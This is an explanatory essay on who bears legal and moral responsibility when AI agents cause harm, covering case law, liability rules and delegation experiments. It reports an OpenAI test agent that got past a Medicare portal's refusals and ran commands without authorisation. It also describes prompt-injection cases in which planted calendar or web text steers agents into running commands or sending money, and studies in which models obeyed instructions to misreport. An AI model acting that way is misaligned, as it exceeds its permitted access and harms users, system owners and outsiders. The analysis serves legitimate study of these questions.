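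Even if Comet's browser string gave its real name, Amazon couldn't tell whether the user was clicking herself or had asked the Assistant to shop. A shop that blocked the name would also turn away people shopping by hand. Amazon asked instead for a signal that the agent is active. The makers of Vivaldi and Brave can say that they use Chrome's string to get pages that work properly. Perplexity can't use that excuse for withholding the signal, because it could send the signal without changing the browser's name.

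There is a good case for requiring the signal when an agent logs in to an account or spends money, because the shop could use it to watch for hijacked agents or limit automated orders. But under current law, a shop that receives the signal can refuse the agent, so an honest vendor would lose access while a dishonest one kept it. Requiring identification would be fairer if shops also had to give a good reason for refusing agents, as Pattison and colleagues propose. A shop that knew an agent was placing an order could, for example, show the user the kettle and ask her to confirm the purchase before charging her.

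## Who is legally liable when an agent causes harm

The Ninth Circuit treated Comet's agent as the user's tool when it decided who was accessing Amazon, but it left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the law of compensation for harm. Liability involves three questions: whether the user must honour what the agent agreed to, whether she must pay for harm it did to others, and whether she or the victim can recover compensation from the vendor or the tool maker. The answers can differ for the same act. A user might have to pay a shop for a kettle she never wanted, yet have a claim against the vendor whose agent chose it.

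An attacker who plants hostile text for an agent to read is liable to everyone they harm. But attackers are often anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, so someone else usually bears the loss.

### Contracts made by a program

According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that starts an action or responds to messages without a person reviewing each step. Claude and Comet both fit this definition. Under Massachusetts's version of the Act (Massachusetts General Court, *Section 14*), two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did.

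The drafters explained that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine. A user who sends an agent to buy a kettle therefore can't escape the contract just because she never saw the order. But section 14 only removes that objection, and a court must still decide whether the order was the user's act. The drafters' examples included a computer that reorders stock when supplies run low. They expected that later programs might act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left it to the courts to adapt the definition.

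The Act also protects a person who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's program. Suppose a user ordering a kettle types "10" instead of "1" in a shop's automated checkout and gets no chance to correct it. She can cancel if she promptly tells the shop, follows its instructions for returning the kettles, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

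If her agent turns one kettle into ten, the rule doesn't protect her, because the mistake wasn't hers. She must rely on the general law of mistake, which usually lets her cancel if the shop had reason to know that something was wrong. An order for ten kettles might not alert a shop, but an order for ten thousand from a private household should. In practice, she loses little protection by using the agent, because most shops show a confirmation page, and the rule doesn't protect a human customer who had that chance to correct the order.

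The customer has a better argument if the seller misled the agent. A hotel that plants text on its page to make agents book a suite can't plausibly claim it believed the customer wanted one.

### A company's own chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on the airline's website told him that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date their ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within days. The chatbot's answer had included a link to a page that ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

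Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the company was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site more than another. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

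The decision has limited authority. Business Law Today points out that the tribunal is not a court, and Hedley (2024), in an email to other academic lawyers titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought the tribunal's analysis rather superficial. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation because Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on that information and lost money. It didn't hold that the chatbot had made a contract for a cheaper fare.

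The tribunal's reasoning still extends naturally to a user whose agent deals with strangers. If her agent tells a buyer that her car has never been in an accident, she can't avoid responsibility by saying that the agent made the claim. But *Moffatt* doesn't help decide whether a user or a vendor is liable, because Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own site and the customer had no part in running it.

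### When a payment is unauthorized

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, protects US consumers when money leaves their bank accounts electronically. It treats a transfer as unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave a card, password or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that that person may no longer use it.

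This exclusion applies even if that person disobeys her. If she gives her brother a debit card to buy a $40 kettle and he spends $900, the bank doesn't have to refund her. The limits on his authority would matter in agency law, but they don't make the payment unauthorized under Regulation E.

Suppose a stranger hides text on a web page that leads a user's agent, which has her banking login, to send him $10,000. If the agent is her tool, she made the transfer herself, much as if the stranger had talked her into it, and Regulation E generally gives her no refund. If the agent's vendor made the transfer, she may still get no refund, because the regulation's definition of an unauthorized transfer excludes transfers made by someone she gave access to. But one could argue that the stranger made the transfer by steering the agent. She never gave him access, so the transfer would be unauthorized.

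Regulation E doesn't mention AI agents, so a court would have to choose among these readings. The last reading fits the theft best, since the stranger chose the amount and the recipient. Banks could reasonably object that this reading would make them cover losses caused by a product they neither chose nor inspected.

Her position is much clearer if the injected text makes the agent reveal her password and the thief then uses it himself, because that is an unauthorized transfer. She bears at most $50 if she tells the bank within two business days of learning about the theft, and up to $500 if she waits longer. If she hasn't reported it 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft, she can also lose whatever the thief takes from then on. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, so the bank can't charge her more for having trusted an agent. Credit cards have their own $50 limit,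 which doesn't protect the cardholder if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority.

### Negligence and vicarious liability

An agent can also harm people who have no contract with its user. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government cybersecurity agency, describes an agent that removed another customer from a waiting list to complete its user's task. The user hadn't explicitly approved this, and the agent couldn't undo it.

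In most such cases, the victim would have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant owed him a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused his loss. The California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025) summarises the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill", except to the extent that victims brought the injury on themselves. Courts often refuse compensation for financial losses without injury or property damage, so the customer who lost his place might get nothing.

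Judging the agent's acts as the user's own wouldn't make her pay for all the harm they cause. Even in (a), where she types the two commands herself, she owes an outsider compensation only if she was careless or meant to harm him. In (d), she never saw the commands, so she could have been careless only in how she set up the agent or what she asked it to do. An outsider could point out that she had connected a calendar that strangers can write to with a tool that runs commands, and had switched off the prompts. The Australian Signals Directorate advises individuals to use agents only for "low-risk, non-sensitive tasks", and a court might consider that advice when deciding what a careful user would do. She could answer that the vendor sold the product for exactly this use and never warned her about the combination.

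The outsider could also sue the vendor for failing to require approval when text from a calendar leads to a command. The outsider would have a weaker case against the calendar tool's maker, because the tool read the calendar correctly.

Vicarious liability makes one person pay for another's wrongdoing. An employer, for example, pays for harm that employees carelessly cause in their work, even if the employer was careful. A program can't legally be an employee, but if a user carelessly sets up an agent as part of her job, her employer may have to pay for the harm that results.

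A user would be worse off if a court treated the agent as her employee rather than her tool, because she would have to pay for its mistakes however careful she had been. A court could also treat the vendor as an independent contractor that performs a service for her with its own equipment, as a removal company does. Customers usually don't have to pay for harm caused by a contractor's carelessness. This comparison fits best when the agent runs on the vendor's servers and the vendor decides how it works.

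### California's AB 316

California's AB 316 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from using the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The Assembly approved the final version by 78 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025). The governor signed it on 13 October 2025, and it took effect in January 2026.

The word "used" extends the rule to users as well as vendors, so neither can defeat the outsider's claim by saying that Claude acted on its own. Under the definition in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, an AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, which covers Claude but probably not an ordinary calendar reader.

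AB 316 still requires a separate legal ground for holding anyone liable. FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* shows that the law expressly lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* calls the ban "narrow but targeted". In (d), the vendor could still blame the stranger who wrote the entry or the user who had turned off the prompts. But it would have trouble arguing that the attack was unforeseeable if it had said publicly, as Anthropic did, that all language models are susceptible to prompt injection.

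### Product liability in the United States and the EU

Under product liability law in most US states, a product can be defective because it departs from its own design, because a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm, or because it lacked a needed warning. The victim of (d) could argue that Claude Desktop should have asked for approval before running commands from a calendar entry. Paz's claim that Copilot, Atlas and Comet do ask for approval would help show that an alternative was practical.

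A product liability claim faces two difficulties in the United States. First, courts disagree about when software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a claim against Character Technologies proceed, treating its chatbot app as a product where the claim concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Second, the victim usually needs to have suffered an injury or damage to property other than the product itself, and it is uncertain whether erased files count.

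The EU's revised Product Liability Directive settles both points for many consumers by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or on the vendor's servers, and by including destroyed data among the losses a victim can claim. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. Older products stay under the 1985 rules.

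Several of its provisions fit (d) closely. A court deciding whether software is defective must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it, such as a calendar reader and a shell. If technical complexity makes a defect or its causal role excessively difficult to prove, the court must presume it once the victim has shown that it is likely. The manufacturer can't exclude liability in its terms. A court can reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if the victim was careless, but not on the ground that an attacker also contributed to the harm.

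The directive doesn't cover many of the losses an agent is likely to cause. Only individuals can claim, and they can't get compensation for money taken from a bank account or for the loss of data used for professional purposes. A programmer who loses her work files would need another legal basis for a claim. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, so a volunteer who wrote a calendar server and gave it away would usually owe nothing under it.

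### Placing the loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply

These rules partly reflect an economic argument that the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Accidents cost society both the damage they do and whatever people spend on preventing them. If the person who can prevent an accident most cheaply has to pay for the damage, he will take precautions that cost less than the harm they avoid, which he has less reason to do if somebody else pays.

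Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million people connect a calendar and a shell to the same agent. Each year, 1 in 20,000 of them suffers an attack like (d), and each attack does $20,000 of damage. That is 50 attacks and $1 million of damage a year. A warning would cost the vendor $100,000 a year and prevent half of the attacks, saving $500,000. Users could prevent the same 25 attacks by each spending an hour a year checking their calendars, but at $20 an hour this would cost them $20 million. The warning is therefore the better precaution, and making the vendor liable gives it a reason to add one.

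A negligence rule would also lead the vendor to add the warning, since leaving it out would be careless. But once the vendor had added it, the victims of the other 25 attacks would bear their own losses of $500,000. If the vendor had to pay for every attack, it would also have a reason to look for protections that no court had thought of.

In other cases, a different person could most easily have prevented the loss. A user can back up irreplaceable photographs for a few dollars a month, and she knows which ones matter. If a criminal takes over a tool maker's account and sends out a malicious update, the tool maker could have protected the account more easily than its thousands of users could have inspected the update. A shop that gets a household's order for ten thousand kettles can take a minute to ask whether the order is genuine.

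Users and vendors can't reliably settle liability themselves through prices and contracts, because a user can rarely estimate the odds of an attack and the outsider who is harmed never signed the contract.

The argument has limits. Courts seldom know what each precaution would have cost, and finding out can cost more than the damage. If the vendor paid for every loss, users would have less reason to keep backups, and careful users would help pay for careless ones through higher prices. A small tool maker without insurance may be unable to pay damages, so the threat of liability has little effect on it. These problems are reasons to divide some losses between the user and the vendor.

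### Who pays in case (d)

Suppose the program from the calendar entry erases personal files on the user's home computer and a friend's personal files on a shared drive. The user and the friend each pay $10,000 to have their files recovered, and nobody can find the attacker. For the negligence row, suppose also that a court holds the vendor 75% responsible and the user 25%, leaving aside the attacker's share.

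| Rule | The user's $10,000 | The friend's $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if nobody was careless | The user | The friend |
| Negligence, with the shares above | Vendor $7,500, user $2,500 | Vendor $7,500, user $2,500 |
| Vicarious liability | Doesn't shift the loss | The user's employer pays her share, if she was at work |
| US product liability, if the agent was defective | The vendor, if erased files count as damaged property | The same |
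| EU directive, if the agent was defective | The vendor, perhaps less a share for her carelessness | The vendor |
| Whoever could avoid it most cheaply, using the numbers above | The vendor | The vendor |

The contract and payment rules don't decide this case, because the agent bought nothing and no money left a bank account. But the user's contract with the vendor may leave her less protected than her friend. If its terms validly exclude liability for negligence, she bears her whole $10,000 loss, while he can still claim $7,500 from the vendor because he never accepted those terms.

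If the program had instead stolen her banking password and the thief had used it to take $10,000, Regulation E would limit her loss to $50, provided she reported the theft promptly. The bank would bear the rest unless it could recover the money.

### An agent with no customer

In all of these cases, a vendor can try to blame the customer who gave the order. OpenAI had no customer to blame for what one of its agents did in Australia in June 2026, because the agent was running in an internal test. The agent was looking for information about public spending on medicines and, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance programme.

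When the portal rejected some of its requests, the agent got the server to carry out instructions without a password. It read internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and that the agent took actions "we had not authorised it to take", according to Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*. An employer might say the same about an employee who broke into an office on his own initiative, but OpenAI built the agent, chose its task, decided which safeguards to leave out and let it use the internet. If Australia sued for its costs and claimed that OpenAI had been careless, it would be no defence that the company did not intend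 the agent's actions.

Intention matters much more in criminal law. Australia's basic offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that a person intended the access and knew it was unauthorised. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. He also called its impact "relatively minor". In November, Head Topics' *Australia to impose criminal penalties on AI companies after Medicare data hack* reported that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences.

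The Australian government is now considering a "failure to prevent" offence, which could punish a company for inadequate precautions even if nobody there intended the harm. Australia already has such an offence for foreign bribery, and a company can defend itself by showing that it had adequate procedures to prevent the bribery. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also promised an AI regulator that could impose significant penalties, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but didn't publish the review's findings. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

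Under the economic argument, OpenAI wouldn't bear the whole loss. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). That suggests the agency running the old portal could also have prevented it, perhaps cheaply. Kwon advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites.

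But OpenAI was in a much better position than the government to report the breach. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August but told the agency only on 10 September, by emailing a public tip address. Kwon agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered, and said that the company should have told those affected much sooner. The review recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting within a fixed time, which both OpenAI and Anthropic have said they would welcome.

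## Moral responsibility for an act one has delegated

An employer may have to pay for an employee's carelessness without having done anything wrong herself, but blaming her means saying that she acted badly. If an AI agent erases files that belong to its user's friend, a court can settle who pays for them, but the friend may still wonder whether he has any reason to resent the user.

### Control and knowledge

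Philosophers usually hold that a person is to blame for an act only if she had control over it, so that she could have done otherwise, and knew the relevant facts. Both conditions go back to Aristotle, who excused acts done under force or in ignorance. The knowledge condition also has to include what someone should have found out. A surgeon who doesn't know about a patient's allergy because he never opened her file is to blame for not knowing.

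Suppose that the downloaded repository is malicious, and that building it erases the friend's files on a shared drive. The two conditions apply to the four ways of running the commands like this:

| | The user's control | What she knew or should have known |
|---|---|---|
| (a) She types the commands | Full | Both commands, and that a build runs whatever its author wrote |
| (b) Her script runs them | Full when she wrote it, and she could have stopped using it | The same, but the repository may have changed since |
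| (c) An agent runs the commands she named | Nearly full, since the model could misread her | The same as in (a) |
| (d) An agent follows a calendar entry | Over the tools, the settings and her request, but not over the choice of commands | At most that agents sometimes follow a stranger's text |

She didn't know in any of these cases that the repository was hostile. Even in (a), her fault is running a stranger's code without checking it, which is much less serious than what the code's author did. In (d), her fault, if any, was less specific and came earlier, when she set up the agent.

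How much she should have known depends on her background. A programmer who has read about prompt injection can't plead ignorance as easily as someone who double-clicked to install two extensions whose descriptions never mentioned the danger.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that some machines act in ways for which nobody can justly answer. In steps, his argument is roughly this:

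1. It is unjust to hold someone responsible for what a machine does unless she had enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. An ordinary machine leaves someone in control. Its manual specifies what it will do, so its operator answers for it while it works as described, and its manufacturer answers if it doesn't.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use, in response to surroundings its manufacturer didn't choose. It learns by trial and error, so some errors are unavoidable.
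4. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can therefore predict or control everything it does.
5. Nobody else had that control, and a machine can't bear responsibility itself.
6. Therefore, nobody can justly be held responsible for some of its acts.

Matthias thinks society won't give up such machines, so the gap will widen. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. In another, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a child.

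He was writing about machines that keep learning after someone buys them. The model behind an agent such as Claude mostly doesn't, because its developer trains it beforehand. But premise 4 can be true of agents for a different reason. What an agent does depends on the text it reads, which can include text that neither Anthropic nor the user wrote, such as the stranger's calendar entry.

However, if the stranger meant harm, premise 5 is false, because he had control and knew what he was doing. There can be a responsibility gap only when nobody intended the result. One possible example is when Claude deleted preferences listed by members of the matchmaking company Keeper.

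Premise 1 is also too strict. A driver who takes a corner too fast can't predict whom she will hit, but she is still to blame for the crash. Matthias says that statistics don't help here, because knowing that 97% of lifts work almost perfectly doesn't guarantee that this one will. But blame for carelessness doesn't depend on a guarantee; it is enough that a careful person would have known the odds and found them too high. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning.

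The argument is more plausible as a matter of degree. The encyclopedia entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises it as the view that the less people can directly control a technology, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. This fits the difference between (a) and (d), but it supports reduced blame for the user, not the conclusion that nobody is to blame.

### Who might answer instead

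One reply to Matthias is that the user is responsible for her choice to delegate. Someone who lets an unruly dog off its lead near children is responsible for releasing it, even if she can't predict whether it will bite, because she controls the lead and knows the dog. Likewise, a user who knows that her agent sometimes obeys strangers is responsible for giving it shell access.

This reply limits her blame to what she deserves for her choice. Suppose two users connect the same tools and turn off the same prompts, but only one receives a hostile calendar entry. They made the same choice and took the same risk, so they seem to deserve the same blame, even though only one user's choice led to harm. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. If the risk was small enough for a careful person to accept, neither user did anything wrong, and no one is to blame for the harm unless someone else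 was careless.

Several people can also share the responsibility. The vendor chose the default settings, the tool maker wrote the description, and the user connected the tools. Sharing responsibility needn't reduce anyone's part in it, since two thieves who steal a piano together are each fully to blame for the theft. But small faults can add up to a large harm. If a manuscript is lost because the vendor worded a warning badly, the user skimmed it, and her friend kept his only copy on the shared drive, none of them deserves blame in proportion to the loss.

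People can also take responsibility for things they couldn't have prevented. A father whose small child breaks a neighbour's window apologises and pays for it, even if he was watching the child carefully. Similarly, a user could owe her friend an explanation and help recovering his files because she sent the agent to the drive. This would give the friend most of what he needs. But owing him these things doesn't make her blameworthy, so it answers Matthias only if responsibility means having to explain and repair the harm.

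Finally, some harms have no culprit even without a learning machine. In Matthias's own example, a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. If that is acceptable, it is hard to see why a similar accident with an AI agent should threaten morality. His best answer is that machines will make such losses much more common. That is a good reason to insure against them, but it doesn't show that somebody must deserve blame for each one.

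A more practical worry is that people could use the gap on purpose by giving a machine tasks they would be ashamed to do themselves.

### What people ask machines to do

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with dice. In their first study, 597 people in the United States each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported, so a false report of six paid more than a true report of three. The researchers randomly assigned them to report the rolls themselves or to have a simple program do it. Some of those using the program wrote an explicit rule for each number. Others chose sample data for it to imitate, or set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". In a second study, with 801 people, participants could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The two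 studies gave nearly the same results:

| How the rolls were reported | Share of people who were honest |
|---|---|
| In person | 95% |
| By a program following explicit rules | About 75% |
| By a program imitating sample data | About 50% |
| By a program given a goal on a dial | About 15% |

The true rolls added up to 35 and the highest possible total was 60, so a participant could gain at most 25 cents by cheating. People may behave differently when more is at stake. The researchers also counted anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy as at least partly dishonest, so the 15% figure may overstate the effect. But the main results held when they analysed the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the dial's labels.

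These results count against the argument that an agent's acts are equivalent to the user's because the user could have done the same by hand. Nearly everyone who reported by hand was honest, though they could have cheated. People had no more permission to lie about a die roll through the program, but far more of them did. Vague instructions can't be the whole explanation, because even when people had to state the dishonest rule themselves, honesty fell by about 20 percentage points, which the researchers hadn't expected.

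Most people give an agent instructions in ordinary language, which can be as vague or as explicit as they like. In a third study, 390 people wrote such instructions for both a human and a machine. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as with explicit rules and far fewer than with the dial. They didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked humans to. In a later study about declaring income for a tax that went to the Red Cross, the difference was significant but small. On average, participants wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85.0%.

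Human and AI delegates differed much more. When told to cheat as much as possible, human delegates complied only about 25 to 40% of the time, although obeying paid them more. Language models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message reduced the models' compliance most, while a general reminder about fairness had much less effect. All four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) date from 2024 or earlier, so newer agents may refuse more often.

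A human delegate can refuse, but an employer can look for one who won't. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) ran three experiments in which people repeatedly either decided how much money to share with someone or hired another person to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when hired people decided, and in many cases close to nothing. According to the later paper *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, people tended to hire those who gave away the least. Köbis and colleagues similarly found that participants who could pick a delegate by its past reports preferred dishonest ones, and were more willing to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

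Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. The paper on the collective risk dilemma, a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, found more cooperation when people delegated to artificial agents. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, participants could secretly let a language model make decisions that affected others. They often did, but payoffs were about the same as when everyone knew they were dealing with a human. The delegate's purpose and who loses if it cheats probably matter as much as the delegation itself.

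### Whom observers blame

In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured blame by letting people spend points to punish each other. They put students in Zurich into groups of four with 20 points to divide. The first player could choose a fair division of five points each, or an unfair one that gave nine each to himself and the second player and one each to the others. He could also leave the choice to the second player. One of the two remaining players could then spend a point to take away up to seven from the rest. In a separate version, the first player could leave the choice to a die roll with a 40% chance of the unfair division.

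| Who chose the unfair division | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The first player | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The second player, after the first delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, after the first player delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to another person reduced the first player's punishment by more than two thirds. Delegating to a die reduced it by about a third, from the 4.64 points lost by players who chose unfairly themselves in that version. Players seemed to anticipate this, since only 17% delegated to the other player when nobody could punish, compared with 56% when somebody could. Delegating also earned them 5.93 points on average after punishment, about a point more than making either choice directly.

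An AI agent selects the action, as the second player does, but like the die, it can't suffer a penalty. If observers treat the agent as a person, its user could escape more blame than she would by leaving the decision to chance.

Recent work suggests that observers give an AI agent some of the blame. Carro and Lagnado's *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) gave about 160 people in the UK and the US one of three stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts. They rated how much the user and the system were each to blame, from 0 to 100.

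| What the user told the system | Blame for the user | Blame for the system |
|---|---|---|
| To make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| To make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither, as the system chose its own goal | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The drop from 86.7 to 49.7 fits the control and knowledge conditions, because a user who only wants to make money hasn't asked for a crime. But the user in the last story hadn't asked for money, and participants blamed her just as much. Perhaps they blamed both users for relying on such a system, or chose a number near the middle because they were unsure. In another of Carro and Lagnado's experiments, adding the system's developer to the story made participants see the user as less of a cause of the harm, but didn't make them see the system as less of a cause.

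When people blame an AI system for an accident, someone else has to bear the loss in the end. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault for accidents involving AI among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system itself. About 36% assigned some fault to the system. The researchers then explained that the system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked the jurors to divide the fault again. Where a juror had blamed the system, some of that blame moved to the victim or the user in 27 to 73% of cases, depending on how the researchers calculated the figure.

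Suppose a juror gives 40% of the blame to the system, 30% to the company, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. If she then spreads the system's 40% in proportion to the other shares, the company has 50%, the user about 33% and the victim about 17%. The victim's share has risen by two thirds, although the juror has learned nothing more about what he did. This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, except that here even the injured person can take on some of the system's blame.

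None of this shows what anyone deserves, and some of the patterns are hard to defend. In the Zurich experiment, a first player who delegated lost 0.24 points if the second player chose fairly and 1.31 if he chose unfairly, although the first player had done the same thing in both cases. *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (Oexl and Grossman, 2013) found that delegating reduced a selfish player's punishment even when the delegate could choose only between two unfair divisions. The delegate was punished more than if the first player had chosen directly. If control matters to blame, the people who punished that delegate were mistaken.

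### How much a vague instruction excuses

Suppose one user tells her agent to leave half of her income out of her tax return. Another tells hers to get her tax bill as low as it can, and the agent also leaves out half of her income. Is the second user any less to blame?

There is a good case that she is. Intending a wrong is usually worse than risking one, and she never decided to commit fraud. Someone who says the same thing to an accountant normally expects him to look only for legal deductions. Delegation would hardly work if people had to list every crime they didn't want committed. This excuses her if she expected an honest return. It doesn't excuse a participant in the die experiment who turned the dial towards profit. The program could raise his earnings only by misreporting, so if he understood the task, he knew he was asking it to misreport.

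Others would say that the two users are equally to blame if both foresaw the fraud and wanted the money. The tax authority loses the same amount, and the second user was counting on that loss just as much. A manager who knows that only fraud will meet a target, and tells his staff that he doesn't care how they meet it, has in effect ordered the fraud. Otherwise people could reduce their guilt by wording their instructions carefully. A user who knows that her delegate rarely refuses also can't easily say that she trusted its conscience.

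On a harsher view, the second user also did wrong by arranging not to know. Giving an explicit order would have made her face what she was doing, and might have stopped her. The vague order gives her an excuse and may leave someone else to take the blame. One objection is that this counts a single fault twice, since being vague was her way of committing the fraud. But vagueness can also make the fraud worse. If she would have dared to hide only a tenth of her income, and the agent hid half, her vagueness made the fraud five times as large.

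How much she is to blame depends on why she was vague. If she expected honesty, she is less to blame, and perhaps not to blame at all. If she knew what would happen, she is at least as much to blame as someone who gave the order openly, and more if she chose her words to avoid responsibility. The experiments can't show which participants belong to which group. Köbis and colleagues think vague goals make cheating easier by letting people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, but they found no clear pattern when they asked participants about their moral emotions. A participant could also have felt innocent after turning the dial to "maximize profit" and still have been to blame.

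In (d), the user who says "take care of it" has nothing to gain from the build and no wrong to hide. Her vagueness is at most careless. If she deserves blame, it is probably more for the tools and settings she chose than for what she said.

Köbis and colleagues recommend against designs that let people easily claim not to know how a machine will interpret their instructions. A tax agent could follow this advice by asking the second user whether she wants to leave out any income before it files the return. If she says yes, she has given the same order as the first user. Otherwise, the agent avoids committing a fraud that she never wanted.
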